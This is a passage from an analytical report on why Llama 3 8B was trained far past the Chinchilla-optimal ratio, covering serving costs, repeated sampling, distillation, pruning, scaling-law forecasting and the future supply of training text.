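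The 1% figure is low for a busy service, which can process many users' requests together. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses 15% in an illustration for Llama 3 70B, and describes how providers accept lower utilization to generate text faster. As a rough estimate, Pope assumes that generation is 30% as efficient as training. At that efficiency, the 12-trillion-token break-even for Llama 3 8B falls to about 3.5 trillion. With the 1% assumption and the typical request used by Sardana and colleagues (70 tokens in, 215 out), it falls to about 0.3 trillion. Both of these break-even figures assume that training and serving hardware have the same price.

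Smaller models can also be less efficient to train, which weakens the case for training them longer. According to Meta's model card, the 8B took 1.3 million GPU hours and the 70B took 6.4 million. The 70B needed almost nine times as many FLOP but only five times as many GPU hours, so the 8B used about 1.8 times as many GPU hours per FLOP. This effect is much smaller than the difference between training and serving.

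A smaller model also needs less memory, which FLOP counts don't measure. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, while a 33-billion-parameter model takes up 66 gigabytes. Many people own hardware that can run the first but not the second.

### Who gains when the weights are free

The calculation so far assumes that one organization pays for both training and serving. But Meta paid for the training and then let almost anyone download the model. Those users pay nothing for training, so a smaller model of equal quality saves them money from the first token. Meta makes a similar point about carbon emissions in the model card, noting that others do not have to repeat the pretraining.

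If the aim is to minimize everyone's total cost, the relevant demand is all the tokens anyone generates with the model, including on private computers, and nobody has a complete count. Only Meta's own use matters for minimizing Meta's costs, which weakens the case for such long training unless Meta gains something else from wide adoption.

Meta's own use was probably large. Zuckerberg told Patel that the company's ratio of inference to training compute is "probably much higher" than at most other companies because it serves so many people, though he gave no figure for the 8B. Meta's largest rivals could not get the same savings from the model without its permission, which the licence requires for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

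### When a model gets several attempts

Sardana and colleagues assume that a model answers each request once. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, consider what happens when it can try repeatedly. They set separate limits for training and inference:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

A model with N parameters and a fixed inference budget C_inf gets k = C_inf/(2N) attempts, so halving the model's size doubles its attempts. The metric is pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 3% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one correct answer in 27 attempts.

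They fitted two versions of this trade-off to 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 deliberately overtrained ones. Both versions favoured much smaller models and much longer training than the Chinchilla rule. In a separate check, they fitted only the other 85 models and predicted the overtrained ones, with average errors of 2.8% and 8.4%.

They also compared models directly, using a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9. The second allows about 27 attempts for a 37-million-parameter model and one for a 901-million-parameter model:

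| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The 37-million-parameter model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter, well above the ratio for Llama 3 8B. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on three tasks. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for the Chinchilla-optimal one. Fine-tuning somewhat reduced the recommended amount of overtraining.

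These results are encouraging for small models, but they may not carry over to Llama 3 8B. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, and some scores are so low that doubling them means little. The comparison may also slightly favor the smaller models. At this training budget, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 460 million parameters, so a 901-million-parameter model would have had only about 5 tokens per parameter, and it was given only one attempt.

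The bigger limitation is pass@k itself, which counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. That makes sense for a program that can be tested automatically, but someone asking a chatbot for medical advice can't tell which of 27 answers is right. In Epoch AI's table, repeated sampling can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training compute when answers are easy to check, but at most about a tenfold increase when they are hard to check.

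The paper's appendix also wrongly describes Llama 2 7B as trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio. The 290 is the model's number of tokens per parameter, another common measure of overtraining, and is about 14 times the recommended 20.

### Distillation from a larger model

Long training is not the only way to get a good small model. The main alternative is distillation. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied at Apple when this is worth the cost. In simplified form, the full cost is

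6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

S is the student, the small model being trained, and T is the teacher, the larger model it learns from. The first term covers training the student, the second covers running the teacher over the student's text, and the third covers training the teacher. A developer who already has a teacher can ignore the third term, and one who has stored the teacher's predictions can also ignore the second.

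Running a 70-billion-parameter teacher over 15 trillion tokens would take 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. With Meta's compute, one could run the same teacher and train an 8-billion-parameter student on only about 3.8 trillion tokens.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Even then, ordinary training catches up once the amount of compute or text passes a threshold, which rises with the student's size. A teacher that is too strong for its student can also make the student worse.

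This suggests that distillation helps least at the end of a very long training run like Llama 3 8B's. But 15 trillion tokens is about 30 times their longest run, so the threshold for an 8-billion-parameter model is uncertain. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use distillation to train the best small models. The two observations are compatible, since a company that already runs a large model can use it as a teacher. Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, was not yet ready for that. Zuckerberg told Patel that the company was considering distillation, but its processors were busy training the larger model. Other developers couldn't freely use Llama 3 as a teacher either, because its licence prohibited using its output to improve models outside the Llama 3 family.

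Another shortcut is pruning, which removes parts of a large model and then retrains what remains. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, cut it roughly in half and retrained it on 50 billion more. When pruned with a method that narrows the layers, the model averaged 66.3% on eight benchmarks. A model of the same shape trained from scratch scored 59.9% after 50 billion tokens and 67.5% after 250 billion. Methods that remove individual parameters kept a small lead in some cases, but the resulting models run little faster on ordinary hardware.

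Comparing the methods at equal token counts also favours pruning, because each token takes more compute to process in the larger original model. The whole pruning process took about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 0.7 × 10^22 for the longer run from scratch. As with distillation, pruning saves compute only if someone else has already trained the large model.

Another kind of distillation trains a small model on a larger one's written-out reasoning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares this with fine-tuning a larger model on ordinary answers. When training and inference compute were matched, the larger model was at or near the best trade-off in most cases, although reasoning helped consistently on open-ended tasks. The reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers. At ten times the length, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute per answer as an 80-billion-parameter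 model that answers directly, so choosing the smaller model no longer saves inference compute.

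## What very long training means for scaling forecasts

Developers can forecast the performance of a compute-optimal model fairly well before they train it, and Meta did so for the largest Llama 3 model. The forecast starts from training compute and assumes an optimal split between model size and amount of training text, so it doesn't work for Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on far more text than is optimal for its size.

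### Meta's forecast for its largest model

To choose the size of its flagship, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Using DeepMind's equal-compute method, the team found the best model at each budget and fitted a power law for the optimal number of training tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives it as

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times its largest experimental budget. This gave a recommended size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

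Anyone who puts 3.8 × 10^25 into the published formula gets a different answer, about 10.5 trillion tokens and a model of roughly 600 billion parameters. Ordinary rounding explains only part of the gap, since the most favourable values that round to 0.29 and 0.53 still give just 14.3 trillion. Reaching 16.55 trillion takes an exponent of about 0.538. (With that exponent, the optimum for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 180 billion tokens, so Meta's "~200B" may have come from its own experiments after all.)

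Adding 0.01 to the exponent and changing nothing else raises the answer by 80%, which is mainly a warning to people who reuse published coefficients. Meta presumably used its unrounded fit, which had to pass through the measured points. If the line pivots around the middle of Meta's budgets, the same change in slope raises the answer by only about 13%. Choosing the wrong size would also have had little effect on the loss. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues puts the two designs' predicted losses within about 0.001 of each other, and Meta noticed that the curves flatten around the optimum as compute grows.

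Meta forecast benchmark scores in two steps. It first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the log-likelihood that its compute-optimal models gave to correct answers on ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from log-likelihood to accuracy, using both these models and the Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute. The forecast only slightly underestimated the flagship's score. That is impressive given how far it extrapolated in compute, although the paper shows the result for just one benchmark.

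For Llama 3 8B, a forecaster should replace the actual training compute with the compute that a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss, which is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP according to the refit. Calculating this requires a formula that separates the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of data.

### Why the runs must cover different ratios

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why that separation fails when every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter. Call the ratio k, so that D = kN. If the exponents for size and data are equal, the Chinchilla formula becomes

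L = E + (A + Bk^−α)/N^α

The runs then determine the sum A + Bk^−α, but not A and B separately. One fit might attribute half of the reducible loss to limited data and another only a quarter, and both would match every run equally well. Their predictions differ when the ratio changes. With α = 0.35, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 94 times as many tokens removes about 80% of the loss caused by limited data, so the first fit predicts a 40% fall in the reducible loss and the second a 20% fall.

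In practice the exponents differ slightly, so the runs contain some information about the split. But Kricheli and colleagues prove that the condition number, which measures how strongly a fit amplifies small errors in the data, grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. The gap is 0.06 with the 2022 Chinchilla coefficients and 0.018 with the refit, so the condition number is about eleven times larger with the refit.

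They also tested this by training about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text in a grid, so the ratio varied freely. They fitted four scaling formulas to each set and used them to predict the loss of models they had left out. The formulas fitted to the grid gave better predictions in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

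That percentage is less decisive than it looks, because the comparisons reuse the same training runs with different random settings for the fitting, and ratios of 1 to 5 are far below those of any current model. In a small trial at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the grid did better 19 times out of 30, which could be chance. It did better only about half the time on other teams' public data, which include larger models. The proof covers runs at a single ratio, not at twelve. The algebra is sound, but nobody has shown how much the problem matters at the scale of Llama 3.

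Meta's experiments varied the ratio of tokens to parameters within each compute budget, so its law for the optimal size doesn't obviously have this flaw. Its benchmark forecast does, because it used only the best model at each budget, and those models have similar ratios. The forecast's success with the flagship is therefore no evidence that the method would work for the 8B. The Sardana and Gadre studies covered a wide range of ratios and largely avoid the problem, though adding very long runs still changed Sardana's fit. As a remedy that takes little compute, Kricheli and colleagues suggest splitting the runs evenly between two distant ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, and spreading each half across model sizes.

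### The rise in tokens per parameter

Forecasters need such fits because developers now train far past 20 tokens per parameter, largely to make models cheaper to serve. According to an August 2025 finding on Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, which covers models anyone can download, the number of training tokens per active parameter had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or roughly 400 tokens per parameter.

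For a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones, because the model uses only part of its network for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. In Epoch AI's data, this comes to 22 tokens per total parameter or 400 per active parameter. The corresponding figures for Moonshot's Kimi K2 are 15.5 and 484.

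Active parameters determine the compute for training and serving, while total parameters determine how much memory the model needs. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from models in which the two counts are the same, so it doesn't specify which count to use when they differ. Some of the reported rise in tokens per parameter therefore reflects the shift to mixture-of-experts models, but the ratio has also risen in models without experts. Meta's 70B models, for example, went from 29 tokens per parameter for Llama 2 to 214 for Llama 3 in nine months.

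Small models have been trained much further past the Chinchilla optimum. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives token counts for three of them, and DeepSeek's model card covers its V4 models. The figures for Liquid AI's models come from a repost of its announcement in API Evangelist's *LFM2.5-350M* (2026) and from AI Productivity's *Liquid AI Releases 8B MoE Model Trained on 38 Trillion Tokens*.

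| Model | Year | Training tokens | Per total parameter | Per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | up to 9 trillion | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2025 | 4 trillion | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Liquid AI's 8B mixture-of-experts model | 2026 | 38 trillion | 4,750 | about 38,000 |
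| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | over 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | over 32 trillion | 20 | 650 |

Qwen3 8B is the closest match for Llama 3 8B. It is the same size, but Alibaba released it about a year later and trained it on 2.4 times as much text. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't confirm Epoch AI's growth rate, but they show that 1,875 tokens per parameter is no longer extreme for a small model.

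A model can also have a very high ratio of training tokens to parameters without a large compute budget. LFM2.5-350M took about 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP to train, a twelfth of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. At the other end of the table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has exactly the Chinchilla ratio if all its parameters are counted, and more than 30 times that ratio if only active parameters are counted.

### How long the supply of text will last

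If developers kept raising the ratio of training tokens to parameters for their largest models, they could run short of text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate starts from about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, assumes that 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to use, and allows for several passes through the same text. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule, a single training run would use the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

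Overtraining brings that date forward, but the amount of text needed grows only with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters. With M tokens per parameter and compute C = 6ND, the amount of text is D = √(MC/6). For a fixed compute budget, raising the ratio by a factor of 5 takes 2.2 times as much text, and raising it by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much. Villalobos and colleagues found that the datasets of notable models had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that pace, overtraining by a factor of 5 brings the date forward by about eleven months, and overtraining by a factor of 100 by about two and a half years. This is consistent with their forecasts of 2027 for a factor of 5 and 2025 for a factor of 100.

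The second scenario assumes the largest models are trained at roughly Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters. Meta instead used about 15 trillion tokens for each of the 8B, 70B and 405B models, so the small model added almost nothing to the demand for text. As the full paper points out, models near the frontier tend to be less overtrained because overtraining them is so expensive.

The 2025 date has passed without any sign that open models have used up the stock. The highest count in the table above, 38 trillion tokens, is about an eighth of the central estimate and well below the 100 trillion at the bottom of the range. It is also below the trend. The largest datasets in 2024 typically had roughly 10 trillion tokens, and growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought that to nearly 60 trillion by 2026. Companies with closed models often keep their token counts secret, so they could be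 using much more text.

In 2022 the same group forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024, which also proved too early. It later moved the date to 2028, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work better than curated collections and models can be trained on the same text several times with little harm. The amount of usable text depends on filtering and training methods, which have improved.

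Token counts have also become a poor measure of how much human text a model uses. The Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 32B for one and a half passes through its data. Synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up about 55% of the training mixture for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around a shortage of human text, though they thought it had proved reliable only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

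Researchers give different accounts of how often developers repeat training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) calls repetition widespread, while *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) treats a single pass through the data as typical of large language models. Both could be right if developers train on most web pages once and on their best sources several times.

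Unlike long training on fresh text, repeating data risks overfitting, in which the model fits its training text more closely but gets worse on new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, repeating a dataset of 200 million tokens first lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model and then raised it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports that larger models overfit faster on repeated data, and that strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, reduces overfitting by about 70%. If the effect of model size holds at larger scales, repetition is better suited to small models trained for a long time than to large ones.

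Very long training also complicates the use of the Chinchilla formula. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) objects that the formula uses one symbol, D, for both the number of tokens a model processes and the number of distinct tokens available. A forecaster who sets D to 28 trillion tokens for LFM2.5-350M is assuming that none of the text was repeated.

If text becomes scarce, developers can train larger models on the same amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be worth up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. A shortage would therefore push developers away from designs like Llama 3 8B and toward larger models, which cost more to serve.

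### Forecasting from size and from compute

A forecaster can use a model's parameter count to work out how much memory it needs and what it costs to run, but the count is a poor guide to its ability. In Epoch AI's data, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scores 30% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing gives 25%. Thirteen months later, DeepSeek released a version of Qwen3 8B, trained on reasoning text from its much larger R1 model, that scores 61%. That is about the same as the 60% OpenAI's o1-mini had scored eight months earlier.

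Training compute is a better guide, but it still misses a lot here. The main training of Qwen3 8B took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.4 times as much as Llama 3 8B. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the extra text would have lowered the loss by only about 0.009, so most of the improvement must have come from better data and post-training, including what the model learned from R1. The small model's total doesn't include the compute that DeepSeek spent on R1.

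Training compute can also overstate the ability of an overtrained model such as Llama 3 8B, which used 5.5 times as much compute as its compute-optimal equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. On a rough comparison, the extra compute Meta used to train such a small model offsets about a year of progress in methods.

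In August 2025 Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming GPU, priced under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

Estimates of how far open models of any size lag behind closed ones depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, which developers can't easily tune for, and finds that this gap has been growing since January 2025.

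Epoch AI infers in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that any frontier capability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Forecasters who assumed compute-optimal training would tend to miss this, because they would expect a compute budget like Llama 3 8B's to produce a model with 77 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that model would fill about 154 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming GPU has.
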